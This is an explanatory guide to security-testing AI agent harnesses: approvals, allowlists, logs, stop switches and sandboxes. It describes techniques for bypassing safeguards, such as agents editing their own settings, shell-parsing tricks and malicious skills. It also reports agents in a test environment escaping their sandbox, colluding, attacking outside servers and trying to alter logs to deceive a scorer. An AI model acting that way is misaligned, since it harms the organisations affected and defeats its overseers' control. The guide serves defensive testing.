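Changes to VS Code itself appear in Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), release notes dated 11 September. The agent must now ask before it edits certain files. By default these include files in common system folders, files outside the project, and dotfiles, whose names start with a dot and which often hold settings. The developers also renamed the setting that turns off all confirmations and added a warning the first time someone uses it. They chose not to carry over the old value, so everyone who had turned the setting on had to do so again. The CVE does not appear in the notes, so these changes may be part of the fix or a later addition to it.

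A retest that tried only the original setting could have passed while similar routes remained open. Rehberger also found that the agent could write to a file of tasks for the editor to run and could add malicious tool servers, which are programs that supply tools to an agent. He warned that one agent could edit the settings of another in the same folder. Asking a person to approve edits is a weaker repair than removing write access, because the person has to recognise that a small edit to a settings file matters. The invoice agent never needs to edit its own settings, so its owner can remove that access, but a coding agent sometimes has to edit configuration files as part of its job.

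### Protected settings that nobody listed

OpenClaw needed several repairs to stop its agent from changing protected settings. GitHub Advisory Database's *Agentic Consent Bypass* (2026) reports that the agent could silently turn off approval for commands until version 2026.3.28. GitHub Advisory Database's *Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings* (2026) describes further gaps, which version 2026.4.20 fixed. The guard on protected settings had not covered those for the sandbox, plug-ins, tool servers and Gateway logins, among others. The fix also blocked indirect changes made through overrides for individual agents or through single entries in a list.

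That still wasn't enough, because the guard's hand-maintained list lagged behind new settings. Version 2026.4.23 reversed the rule, as GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains. The guard now refuses every change by the agent except to a few prompt and model settings and the rules on when the agent responds to a mention of its name.

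Hand-written tests can go out of date in the same way, because nobody writes a test for a setting they have forgotten. Testers can avoid this by generating the tests from the schema, the machine-readable description of every setting the software accepts. For each setting, the tests try to write a new value globally, as an override for one agent, and as a list entry where that applies. A test fails if the software accepts a change to a setting that isn't on the short list of permitted ones. A new setting then gets its tests as soon as a developer adds it to the schema.

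Some settings are dangerous no matter who chooses them. OpenClaw runs sandboxed commands in Docker, which isolates programs in containers, and it used to pass its sandbox settings to Docker unchecked. Suwansathit and colleagues explain that one such setting could give the sandboxed agent access to Docker's control connection, and through it to the whole machine. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed 6, because OpenClaw had relied on Docker's defaults and had almost no validation of its own. Testers should therefore also submit unsafe values from an administrator's account and check that the software rejects them.

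### Why command allowlists fail

Suppose the invoice agent proposes a payment of "60.000" euros. The policy service reads the dot as a decimal point and approves a payment of sixty euros. The bank reads the dot as a thousands separator and sends sixty thousand. The limit failed even though both programs followed their own rules correctly.

A command allowlist relies on a filter that reads each command an agent proposes and checks whether it is on the list. If it is, the text goes to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands and starts other programs. Shells have complicated rules for quotation marks, line breaks and commands nested inside other commands. Unless the filter applies exactly the same rules, it may approve one command while the shell runs another.

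The disagreements can take different forms, as in three flaws that OpenClaw's developers patched between 22 and 24 February 2026. The first was the abbreviated option, which a rule recognised only by its full name. The second involved a line break inside quotation marks. GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's system.run allowlist bypass via shell line-continuation command substitution* (2026) describes how the filter accepted the text as a permitted command, but the shell also ran a second command inside it. The third involved programs that bundle many small utilities and choose between them by the first word after the program's name. If an owner permanently approved one use of such a program, the filter could treat that as approval for other commands run through it.

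Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that a filter can identify a command from its text alone. The developers diagnosed a related flaw similarly, and an entry in the GitHub Advisory Database attributes it to a "policy/runtime interpretation mismatch". Even a filter that identifies every command correctly can fail if a permitted program can start others, as IBM's testers found with the GitHub assistant.

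One fix is to make the filter determine what the shell will do with each command. Suwansathit and colleagues also suggest bypassing the shell for allowlisted commands. The harness would start the program directly and pass its arguments as separate items, so no shell could reinterpret the text. This would be easier to test, but the agent could no longer chain several commands in one line.

OpenClaw now ties each approval to the exact command, its working folder, its environment and the contents of the files it uses. It refuses to run the command if any of these change, and it refuses any shell command it can't tie to these details. VulnCheck's *Allowlist Bypass in Shell Inline-Command Parsing* describes another flaw that remained after the February patches, in which some commands took a path through the parser that skipped the allowlist decision. Version 2026.5.12 fixed it.

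### Finding the disagreements

Differential testing looks for inputs that two programs treat differently. A tester can check a command filter this way by running a command in the shell and comparing the programs that start to those the filter predicted. The test fails if the filter approves the command and a program it didn't predict starts. The tester doesn't need to know in advance which commands are dangerous, because the comparison determines whether the test passes.

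The shell has to run inside a disposable machine with no network and no real data. Testers can replace the programs on that machine with stand-ins that only record the name and arguments of each call. The shell, its version and the operating system should match those in production, since the rules vary between shells. VS Code, for example, ignores case in its approval rules when the shell is PowerShell.

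The test inputs come from a fuzzer, a program that automatically generates large numbers of test cases, usually by altering valid examples or by combining pieces according to a grammar. It works better to start with ordinary commands from the agent's own work and vary their quoting, spacing, line breaks, options and nesting than to use purely random characters, most of which the shell would reject as errors. When the fuzzer finds a disagreement, it can remove parts of the command until only the cause is left, and developers can keep that short version as a permanent test.

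The comparison also finds harmless commands that the filter refuses. These aren't security flaws, but they interrupt legitimate work, so the owner should know about them. A long run with no disagreements is encouraging, but it covers only the kinds of variation the fuzzer can produce. If the fuzzer never generates a command that uses a bundled utility program, it won't find a flaw in how the filter handles one.

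The same method works for the payment limit. The tester writes amounts with different separators, currency symbols and numbers of decimal places, sends each one to both the policy service and a test copy of the bank's interface, and compares the parsed values.

### Testing all 81 combinations

Rules can also conflict, as IBM's team found with OpenClaw's global, agent, session and tool levels. There are few enough combinations to test them all, so fuzzing is unnecessary here.

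Suppose each of the four scopes can allow a tool, deny it or leave it unset. That gives 3^4 = 81 combinations per tool. Before testing them, someone has to write down which setting prevails when they conflict. Two common rules are "deny wins", under which a denial at any scope blocks the tool, and "most specific wins", under which the narrowest scope with a setting decides. In the table, the scopes run from broadest to narrowest, and the harness refuses a tool that is unset at every scope.

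| Global | Agent | Session | Tool | Deny wins | Most specific wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Unset | Unset | Unset | Allowed | Allowed |
| Allow | Unset | Unset | Deny | Refused | Refused |
| Deny | Unset | Allow | Unset | Refused | Allowed |
| Allow | Deny | Unset | Allow | Refused | Allowed |
| Unset | Unset | Unset | Unset | Refused | Refused |

Under "deny wins", a tool is available only if at least one scope allows it and none denies it, which happens in 2^4 − 1 = 15 combinations. Under "most specific wins", the deciding setting is "allow" in half of the 80 combinations that have any setting, so the tool is available in 40. Those 40 include all of the 15, so the two rules give different results for the other 25.

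In each of those 25, a narrower scope allows something that a broader one denies. Whether that is acceptable depends on who can write to each scope. If clerks can change session settings and only administrators can change global ones, a "most specific wins" rule lets a clerk override an administrator.

Products use different rules to decide which setting takes precedence, and some use more than one. In OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools*, a denial always wins in the tool lists, but an agent's own sandbox settings override the global ones. Yet the page's troubleshooting advice tells owners to look for a global sandbox setting that overrides the agent's. Docker's agent software blocks a tool if either the global or the agent-level rules deny it. Under Microsoft Azure's *Tool Access Policies*, only global rules can deny a tool, but any user can allow a tool for one conversation, which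 overrides a global rule to ask for approval. A tester who assumed that denials always win in these products would report some correct behaviour as a flaw and miss some real flaws.

"Unset" can also cover two different cases. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* explains that once an allow list contains anything, it blocks every tool that isn't on it. A scope whose list omits the tool therefore blocks it, while a scope with no list does not. Treating these cases separately gives each of the four scopes four values, for 4^4 = 256 combinations, which a computer can still test quickly.

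For each combination, the tester loads the settings, has the script call a harmless imitation tool, and checks whether the tool ran. The expected results have to come from the written rule, not from the harness's code. The test also has to make a real call. Rapid7, a security company, lists a flaw in which OpenClaw added some bundled tools after it had applied its policy filters. A test that checked only the filter's output would have passed, even though the agent could call the tools. Version 2026.4.20 fixed the flaw.

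Renaming a tool can cause a similar failure. After OpenClaw renamed its image-inspection tool, older settings could still contain the old name. OpenClaw's *Tool policy* refers owners to a repair command that updates the lists. Until they run it, a denial under the old name might not block the renamed tool. Testers should repeat the 81 cases after a rename, using settings saved from the previous version.

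### Tools and skills as sources of instructions

Installing a tool adds its description to the model's input, so whoever writes the description can try to direct the agent. The author of a skill has more scope to do this, because a skill consists largely of instructions. OpenClaw gives those instructions the same standing as instructions from the owner.

Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill on OpenClaw's public registry that exploited that trust. It posed as a tool for financial data and claimed to need another program first. The agent relayed the installation instructions to the user, who would have installed malware by following them. The skill never provided any financial data. The harness's command rules didn't apply because the user, not the agent, was meant to run the program. Scanning the skill's files for harmful code wouldn't have helped either, because they contained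 only directions to the malware.

Suwansathit and colleagues recommend reviewing skills before publication, signing them cryptographically, and labelling their text so that the model can distinguish it from the owner's instructions. When OpenClaw installed a skill, it did not check who had published it or whether anyone had altered it since. A signature would allow both checks, but the author of a malicious skill can sign it too, so signing works only if someone also decides which publishers to trust.

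Registration is the step that makes a tool or skill available to the agent. Testers can try to get past it in several ways:

- They place a tool definition in a folder that the agent can write to and check that no new tool appears. VS Code used to pick up tool servers from other applications automatically, but version 1.104 turned this off by default.
- They alter one file in a signed skill and check that the harness refuses to install it.
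- They install a skill that specifies a destination outside its own folder. An entry in the GitLab Advisory Database describes an OpenClaw flaw that could let a skill's own metadata do this.

A tool can also change after someone has approved it. Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker who controls a tool server can change its descriptions or its responses at any time. To detect a changed description, the harness can record a hash of each tool's name, description and arguments at approval and compare it with the current version before every call. The test takes five steps:

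1. Register a harmless tool called "look up supplier" on a test server and have an administrator approve it.
2. Change one sentence of its description on the server.
3. Call the tool from the session that is already open, then from a new one.
4. Check that the harness refuses both calls, logs the change and shows an administrator the old and new text.
5. Restore the original description and check that the tool works again.

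The test uses the open session because a harness that compares hashes only at startup would miss a later change. The tester should then repeat the test with a changed argument, such as a new field for the supplier's bank details.

A hash of the description can't detect a change in what the tool does. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes a calculator plug-in that behaves normally until a particular prompt triggers its hidden function. The tester can imitate this by leaving the description unchanged and having the server return hostile text. The agent's permissions should still limit what it can do, just as they should when it reads a hostile email. Huang's guide includes a related test of whether instructions from one tool server can change how the agent uses another.

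Hashes also flag harmless updates. If a supplier corrects spelling mistakes every week, an administrator will soon approve changes without reading them. Highlighting the changed words speeds up each review, and an owner can reduce the number of reviews by accepting updates on a fixed schedule.

### What strict rules cost

People use agents to save time, and every refusal or request for permission reduces the time saved. Developers of coding tools have responded by offering looser settings. GitHub (2026) announced in April that VS Code users could choose a permission level for each session. At the Autopilot level, agents approve their own actions and keep working until the task is done. The main question for a tester is whether the agent can select that level itself.

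Strict rules can also backfire if they interrupt people so often that they turn the rules off. VS Code's developers noticed that people were turning off all confirmations without thinking enough about the consequences. Some wrongly believed they had to do this to auto-approve terminal commands. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* now steers users towards loosening rules for a single session instead of for every project.

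GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin told The Stack that developers may eventually need fewer confirmations as models advance. But he also found that Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant model in his tests, could still be reliably tricked. Newer models may resist more attacks, which would justify asking less often about ordinary edits, but not letting the agent change its own permissions. The invoice agent, for example, doesn't need to edit the policy file to do its work.

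Narrower tools can also make strict rules less burdensome. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on agents that help run the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility in the United States. It recommends giving an agent one tool that acquires an image at a given position, instead of separate tools for moving motors, opening shutters and reading detectors. The single tool enforces the safe limits. Low-level access remains available for setup and diagnosis as "a deliberate escape hatch".

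This approach suits the invoice agent, which needs tools to look up a supplier, read an invoice and propose a payment, but doesn't need a terminal. A payment tool with fields for the supplier, invoice number, amount and currency is much easier to test than a tool that accepts any command. It can also take the amount as a whole number of cents, which removes the disagreement over "60.000".

Narrow tools suit a coding agent less well, because developers want it to run whatever commands a project needs. Someone also has to write and maintain each tool, and if the tools don't cover enough of the work, people will use the escape hatch routinely. It makes more sense to let a coding agent keep the terminal but run it in a sandbox that can't reach the agent's settings, credentials or tool list. The agent can then run almost any command but can't change its own permissions.

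Owners can measure how much a stricter rule disrupts ordinary work by running the same routine tasks before and after the change and comparing how many the agent completes, how often it stops to ask, and how long people take to answer. If the rule blocks 5 of 50 routine invoices, the owner can look at those five and decide whether to change the rule or add a tool that handles them.

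## Testing approvals, logs and the means of stopping the agent

The invoice agent's approval queue, log and stop switch depend partly on people, but a tester can check the software in each without judging how careful the clerk is.

### What an approval has to guarantee

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, compare an agent's approval step with a second login factor, such as a code on a phone. The phone helps because a thief who stole the password doesn't have it. By the same reasoning, an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce the approval and it covers exactly the action that then runs.

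For the invoice agent, this leads to the tests below. A script replaces the model, as in the assumed-breach tests.

| Property | Test | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk sees the action that will run | The script proposes a payment with a description that gives a different amount | The screen shows the amount from the payment request itself |
| The approved action is the one that runs | The payee changes after the clerk approves | No money moves |
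| The agent can't approve | The script sends an approval from the agent's service account | The server refuses it |
| An approval expires and works once | The tester uses an approval after its expiry time, and another one twice | The late payment never leaves, and the repeated one leaves once |
| The gate fails closed | The tester disconnects the approval service | No payment leaves |

What the clerk sees is important because many approval screens show the agent's own description of what it is about to do. In IBM's test of the GitHub assistant, a user's tag counted as consent to text that the user couldn't fully see. Kodathala and colleagues used 15 language models as automated approvers to compare descriptions written by the agent with descriptions that software built from the action itself. In one case, the agent was about to email a report to a recipient the user had never mentioned. All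 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, but refused it when they saw the software's. Across all the attacks, the software's descriptions raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%, although the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. No people took part, so these figures don't predict how a clerk would do.

A gate also has to hold back every action that needs approval, even when the agent requests several at once. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, another action from the same step could run while the person was still deciding, which made a refusal useless. With real models choosing the actions, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It never happened when every action had to pass through a separate gate that Khan built outside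 the framework.

The 215 runs came from three tasks that Khan chose because they tend to trigger the problem. On an independent benchmark of customer-service tasks, the models usually requested consequential actions one at a time, so the failure is probably much rarer in ordinary work. It is still easy to test for. The script proposes two payments in one step, the clerk leaves both waiting, and the tester checks that neither has reached the test bank. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) recommends similar automated checks that the agent halts before anything has changed and that it obeys both an approval and a refusal when it resumes.

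Some approvals work only once in normal use but can work again after a crash. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, or harnesses, and found five in which restoring an earlier saved state made an approved action run twice. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a gate that records its decision and marks the approval as used in a single database transaction, so neither can happen without the other. To check whether an approval can be reused, the tester backs up the harness just after a payment is approved, lets the payment go through, restores the backup and resumes. The bank should have received exactly one payment.

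### When the payee changes after approval

Suppose the invoice agent proposes at 10:00 to pay €8,400 to a supplier whose account on file is account A. The clerk compares the proposal with the invoice and approves it at 10:05. A minute later, someone changes the supplier's record to account B. At 10:10 the harness sends the payment. If the proposal contains only the supplier's name, the harness looks up the account number at that moment and pays B, although the clerk approved a payment to A.

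European rules for online payments already address this problem for human payers by making the code that a payer enters valid only for a particular amount and payee. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that use a web browser. Its software records the recipient and amount that the user approved, compares them with the outgoing request just before sending it, and aborts if they differ. In 24 test scenarios with five open models, the software reduced the attack success rate from 68–100%, depending on the model, to zero. It blocked no legitimate actions, although the agents completed only 78% of the legitimate tasks.

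The invoice agent's test follows the same sequence:

1. The script proposes €8,400 to account A, and a test clerk approves it.
2. Before the harness sends the payment, an administrator changes the supplier's record to account B.
3. The tester checks that neither account has received money, that the proposal is back in the queue with both account numbers visible, and that the log records the mismatch.
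4. The tester repeats the test with a changed amount, currency and invoice number.
5. The tester runs it once more with no change and checks that account A receives exactly €8,400.

The harness could instead pay account A, whatever the supplier's record now contains. The reference design by Kodathala and colleagues does this by running only the stored copy of the approved action. This carries out the clerk's decision, but the payment will fail if the supplier has closed account A. Sending the proposal back to the queue takes a few minutes and makes someone look at the new account number, the most important detail to check for invoice fraud.

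Many runtimes don't provide this protection by default. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test eight approval mechanisms for it, of which three passed, one partly passed and four failed. LangGraph and Agno, for example, ran whatever arguments were in the saved state when the run resumed. A careful developer who knows about these gaps can close several of them.

Comparing the approved text with the final request can still miss a change in what the action does. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes a coding agent that runs exactly the command a person approved, with no attacker involved. That command automatically starts hooks, which are small programs in the project folder, and they do things the person never considered. The supplier lookup creates a similar gap. Testers can find other gaps by listing everything the harness reads between approval and payment, then changing one item at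 a time.

### The survey of approval channels

If the agent can write to the channel through which people approve its actions, it may be able to approve them itself. Mouzouni (2026), in *Context Kubernetes*, surveyed four enterprise agent platforms in April 2026 against a requirement with three criteria:

- The approval channel is outside the environment in which the agent runs.
- The agent can neither read the channel nor write to it.
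- The approver has to authenticate separately, for example with an app on a personal phone.

The platforms were Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce, AWS Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. All four offer some form of human involvement, but none met the full requirement. Eleven of the twelve ratings were "no" and one was "partial". Copilot Studio received the partial rating because it sends requests by email, although the reply comes back as data that later steps of the agent can read. AWS can enforce access rules outside the agent's code, but its confirmations travel through the same session as the rest of the agent's traffic.

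This is fairly weak evidence about how secure the platforms are. Mouzouni worked alone from the vendors' documents, didn't test the products, and proposes a competing design in the same paper. The ban on reading is also stricter than necessary. An agent has to learn whether a payment went ahead, and reading "approved" doesn't let it forge the next approval. Reading is dangerous mainly when the approval is a code the agent could reuse. The survey shows that the vendors didn't document a fully separate channel, which is a good reason to test for one.

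Mouzouni's prototype passed eight tests of its approval channel, most of which would work on other systems. Some checked that the one-time code never appeared in anything the agent could read, that expired and reused codes failed, and that a high-risk action couldn't go through the weaker approval route meant for routine ones. Another test entered 100 wrong codes, all of which the system rejected. If the codes have six digits, 100 random guesses would all fail 99.99% of the time even with no limit on attempts, so a tester should check for the limit directly.

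The invoice agent's most likely weak point is email. If clerks can release a payment by replying "yes" to a notification, the tester should check whether the agent can send that reply from its own mailbox.

Even with separation, a clerk can get too many requests to read. None of the seven runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues could test limited approval requests within a run. The harness should cap these requests, and the tester can check the cap by having the script propose one more payment than the cap allows.

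### Reconstructing events from the log

Section 4.12 of Huang's guide covers actions that nobody can trace. Its tests check whether an agent can act without leaving a record, whether it can change existing records, and whether every action leads back to a responsible person or organisation. A reconstruction exercise covers much of this at once. The tester runs the case of the changed payee, then gives the records to a colleague who wasn't there and asks three questions:

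- Who asked for the payment? The records should identify the email that started the task, the agent and model version that handled it, and the service account it used.
- What did each check decide? They should show the limit in force at the time, the clerk's name, and the payment details on the clerk's screen.
- What changed? They should give the old and new account numbers, the person who changed them, and the bank's response.

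If the tester staged 20 events and the colleague finds 17, the three the colleague missed show where the log needs more detail. The colleague should also compare the log with the bank's records. A payment with no log entry suggests something bypassed the harness, while an entry with no payment suggests the harness logged an action that then failed.

Shared credentials make it much harder to tell who made a request. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from this year's security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommends unique credentials for every run. If the invoice agent and the reporting agent use the same token, the bank's log won't show which one acted. The tester can run both at once and ask the colleague to tell their actions apart. Huang's guide extends the check to any tool or service that the agent triggers, because the audit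 trail often breaks there.

A log entry marked "approved" may also be weak evidence that someone approved the action. According to Kodathala and colleagues, none of the ten runtimes produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. Most store the approval as an unsigned flag, which doesn't show who changed it. In the researchers' reference design, the approver's phone signs a hash of the exact action, and an investigator can check the signature later.

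To test whether the agent can alter the log, the tester uses the agent's service account to try to edit an entry, delete another and turn logging off. All three attempts should fail and appear in the log. A hash chain can reveal changes that the permissions failed to prevent. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so an edit breaks the link to the next entry. Someone who can rewrite the whole file could recompute the chain, so Kodathala and colleagues also use a secret key that the agent doesn't have. Neither the chain nor the key can detect an entry that was false when it was written, so the harness should write the log, not the model.

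Huang also advises keeping sensitive data out of the agent's records. This conflicts with the need to see both account numbers. One solution is to put the last four digits in the main log and the full numbers in a separate store that fewer people can open.

### Four kinds of stop

A stop switch can refuse new tasks, cancel queued actions, end running processes and revoke credentials. Telling the model to stop doesn't replace any of these because, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues, instructions and training can't reliably enforce a person's authority to stop an agent.

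Agent frameworks are weak here too. *Airlock* (2026) compares their stop controls and finds that stopping work in progress is mostly cooperative, meaning that the running code has to comply with a request to stop. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and number of steps. In all six frameworks Khan tested, an action could still take effect after the framework reported the run as cancelled.

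Suppose a clerk notices false invoices and presses the stop switch at 14:00. Forty payments averaging €5,000 have already passed the approval queue and are waiting for a separate program to send them to the bank. The program sends one every 30 seconds, and the next is due at 14:00:15. The agent's service account uses a token that expires at 14:15, and the program renews it when necessary. The bank checks only the expiry time, so it will accept the token until 14:15 even if the company has revoked it.

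| Kind of stop, used alone | What it prevents | What continues | Queued payments sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new tasks | Work on invoices that arrive after 14:00 | Tasks in progress, and the queue | 40 |
| Cancel queued actions | All 40 payments | The agent, which can propose more | 0 |
| End the agent's process | Any further proposals from the agent | The sending program, and the queue | 40 |
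| Revoke the token | Renewal of the token, and so any payment after 14:15 | Any program that has the current token, until 14:15 | 30 |

Ending the agent's process doesn't stop the queued payments, and €200,000 still leaves the company over the next 20 minutes. Revoking the token stops only the last ten payments, worth €50,000. Ending the sending program as well would stop the payments for the moment, but they would stay in the queue, and many servers restart a failed program automatically. The test should therefore include a restart with a fresh token, to confirm that the old payments don't go out.

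Using all four stops together prevents every queued payment. A copy of the token on another machine would still work until 14:15, and only the bank can stop it sooner, by blocking the account or by checking each token against a list of revoked ones. To measure how long a copied token keeps working, the tester can keep a copy of a test token and send the test bank a one-cent payment every few seconds after the stop.

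The order of the steps also affects the result. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes an isolated environment for agents that closes all outgoing connections as soon as a stop begins, before it shuts anything down. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that stopping an agent can set off new activity, for example if another task starts when the agent's regular signal disappears, so that task must be disabled first. It recommends a shutdown controller that works from records the agents can't modify. The controller cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules, revokes access and then looks for anything left over.

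A confirmation message is weak evidence that a stop has worked. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that a queued message can still take effect after a cancellation has succeeded, the process has ended and the token has been revoked. Their protocol therefore allows three results: no further action can happen under the old authority, some still can, or the evidence is inconclusive. If the bank can't confirm whether it accepted a payment at 13:59, the result is inconclusive, even after ten minutes with no further activity.

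### Time to containment

Dehghantanha defines time to containment as

TTC = t_contain − t_start,

where t_start is when the incident began and t_contain is when an automatic switch or an operator contained it. The result depends heavily on what counts as containment. Suppose the false invoices began to have an effect at 13:40, and the clerk's switch only revokes the token. Measured to the press of the switch, containment took 20 minutes. Measured to 14:15, the last moment at which the agent's token could pay anyone, it took 35. The longer figure is more useful because 30 payments left in the final 15 minutes.

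It also helps to report the two parts separately, since they need different repairs. Better alerts could shorten the 20 minutes before anyone reacted. Shorter-lived tokens would reduce the 15 minutes that followed. If the token had expired at 14:01, revoking it would have let through two payments instead of 30. (The phrase has another meaning in Huang's guide, which lists time to containment for identified vulnerabilities, something closer to a repair time.)

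Dehghantanha recommends repeating drills and reporting both the median and the slowest results. If 18 of 20 drills take ten seconds and two take 15 minutes, the median is ten seconds, but in one incident in ten the agent could keep doing damage for 15 minutes. Drills should also use agents that have been running for a while. Tracekit Box checks for a containment order every 2 seconds during an agent's first minute and usually every 15 seconds after that, so a drill on a newly started agent would make the stop look faster than it usually is.

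### Disconnecting the controls

Fault injection means breaking a component on purpose to see how the rest of the system reacts. For the invoice agent, the tester disconnects the approval service, the log store and the policy service in turn. Each time, the script tries the same actions: read an invoice, propose a payment, send an approved payment and change a supplier's bank details. The tester records which ones succeed and then presses the stop switch, which should work in every case.

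| Disconnected | What the agent may still do | What it must not do | What to check after reconnection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval service | Read invoices and prepare proposals | Send any payment that lacks a valid approval | Old proposals don't count as approved |
| Log store | Read invoices, if the harness can save log entries locally | Send a payment with no record of it | The saved entries arrive complete and in order |
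| Policy service | Read invoices | Send a payment of any amount | The harness uses the current limit, not an old copy |

A clean disconnection is the easiest fault for software to handle, so the tester should also make each service respond very slowly, return an error, and return a reply that the harness can't parse. These faults can trigger different code paths. *Airlock* notes that CrewAI lets developers run a check before each tool call, but that some errors in the check let the call go ahead. A test that only made the check reject the call would miss this.

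Written designs often specify the right behaviour. Mouzouni's design denies every request when its permission engine is unavailable, and an automated checker found no exception in 4.6 million states of a formal model. That is good evidence for the design, but the code can still differ from the model. Song gives a scenario for testing a running agent that moderates product reviews. In it, the policy service is down, and a simulated customer presses the agent for its best guess. The agent should say that it can't retrieve the policy, leave the review unpublished and pass it to a person.

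Section 4.2 of Huang's guide covers cases in which the human or automated checker becomes unavailable. Testers delay the human's response, cut the alert channel, and check whether the system escalates or switches to another channel, such as text messages. For the invoice agent, a proposal that nobody has answered after two hours might go to a second clerk, then expire at the end of the day if it is still unanswered. It should never count as approved just because nobody objected.

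### What failing closed costs

An agent that refuses to act whenever a control is down will be unavailable more often. If each of the three services works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all three are up together 0.999³ ≈ 99.7% of the time. In a 30-day month, the agent would be unable to pay for about 2.2 hours, compared with 0.7 hours if it depended on only one service. An attacker who can overload the policy service could also stop all payments.

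A delay of a couple of hours hardly matters for invoices due in 30 days, so the invoice agent should fail closed. The decision is harder for an agent that adjusts the cooling in a data centre, because doing nothing can also cause damage. The safe response to a missing control might then be to switch to a fixed temperature setting that needs no model or approval. The test would check that the system reaches that setting, not just that it refuses new commands.

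A compromise is to let the harness use its last copy of the policy for a short time. If the copy stayed valid for ten minutes, brief outages would not interrupt the agent's work, but if an administrator lowered the payment limit during one, the old limit could apply for up to ten more minutes. An owner might accept that risk only for payments under €500.

Owners also need to know how often the agent refuses work that it could safely have done. Song counts these refusals as failures and sets a limit on them, partly so that an agent can't pass its safety tests by sending everything to a person. If refusals are frequent, staff may ask a developer for a way around the gate. Letting an authorised employee pay an urgent invoice directly at the bank, under their own login, is safer because the agent's gate stays closed. The tester can test this route by asking the employee to make one such payment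 while the approval service is down.

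## Running the tests without causing harm

If a tester disconnects the invoice agent's approval service on the live system and a payment still goes out, the test costs real money. Most other attacks on a live agent also do real damage when they succeed. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* points out that a production agent that follows a hostile instruction actually calls the tool, sends the email and alters its memory. Testers therefore prefer to work on a copy, but a copy can lack the permissions that make the live system unsafe.

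Suppose the invoice agent's service account gained the right to edit supplier records two years ago, and nobody removed it. A developer who builds a test copy from the written specification creates a new account without that right. Every attack on the supplier records then fails on the copy, even though the live agent can still redirect payments.

### What to test on the copy

The tester can solve much of this problem by comparing the two systems before the test. They export the account permissions, tool list, policy file and software versions from both and look for differences. Reading the live settings doesn't move any money, and an unexplained difference may be a finding about production.

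A few questions can only be answered on the live system, such as whether the real bank refuses a revoked token. The tester can keep these tests as small as possible, for example by attempting a one-cent payment between two of the company's own accounts at a time agreed with the bank. Tests that might expose personal data should run only on the copy, because nobody can reverse a leak.

Realism also matters less when a script replaces the model. A model may change its tool calls depending on where it runs, or try another route when one fails, but a script does neither. It therefore makes sense to run most control-plane tests with scripts and to use the real model only for questions about the model.

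### Building the test environment

AWS recommends testing on a copy of the production agent that has the same architecture, tools and data flows but separate memory, tool endpoints and permission limits. Before each test, the owner lists which endpoints, tools and data stores are in scope and which are excluded. Network rules and access policies then enforce that list. Where several agents work together, AWS suggests testing each link between them before testing the whole chain. AWS rates the risk of skipping these steps as medium, which looks too low after the incidents of 2026.

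The test agent needs its own credentials, and production systems should reject them. AWS advises keeping them in a vault, replacing them after each round of testing and checking who used them, because test credentials often end up in logs and reports.

The tester should invent the suppliers, invoices and bank accounts, and check that no invented company shares its name with a real one. Made-up web addresses can use an ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that it never leads to a public website. Invented invoices are usually tidier than real ones, so the tester can copy the odd layouts of real invoices and replace every name and number.

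Outgoing connections should fail unless their destination is on a short list. Each service on that list needs the same scrutiny as the agent, because a service that can reach the internet may pass the agent's requests along.

Spending limits belong with the provider, or in code the agent can't change. The runaway accounting agent in Mandiant's September report spent roughly $3.33 per call, so a $200 cap would have ended its run after 60 calls.

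After each trial, the tester discards the agent's memory and files and restores a clean copy. Someone with the authority to stop the test has to be on duty and have a written rule for when to stop it. The rule might be that any contact with a system outside the scope ends the run, even if it seems to have done no harm.

### The test system has a control plane too

A test system has accounts, network rules, scoring settings, monitors and a stop switch. If the agent under test can change them, it can escape the test or falsify the result, just as an invoice agent with write access to the policy file can raise its own payment limit.

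OpenAI found this out in the summer of 2026. It was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, with its usual safeguards against misuse turned off. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could reach an internal package server that supplied software libraries, and that server could reach the internet. Many of the sandboxes used the same login for the server.

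According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in earlier training runs began leaving notes for each other on the server in May. Agents later exploited flaws in the server to send requests to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, counted roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of the attack, so their count doesn't cover what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems.

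The agents also harmed those systems. Staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on the package server. One agent had replaced a trusted test component in the server's storage with its own version so that the target it had to attack would run its code. OpenAI found no sign that any target had loaded that version. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI also found that the models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated scorer. Changing the logs that the scorer read would have made good scores unreliable, but none of the attempts OpenAI saw did so.

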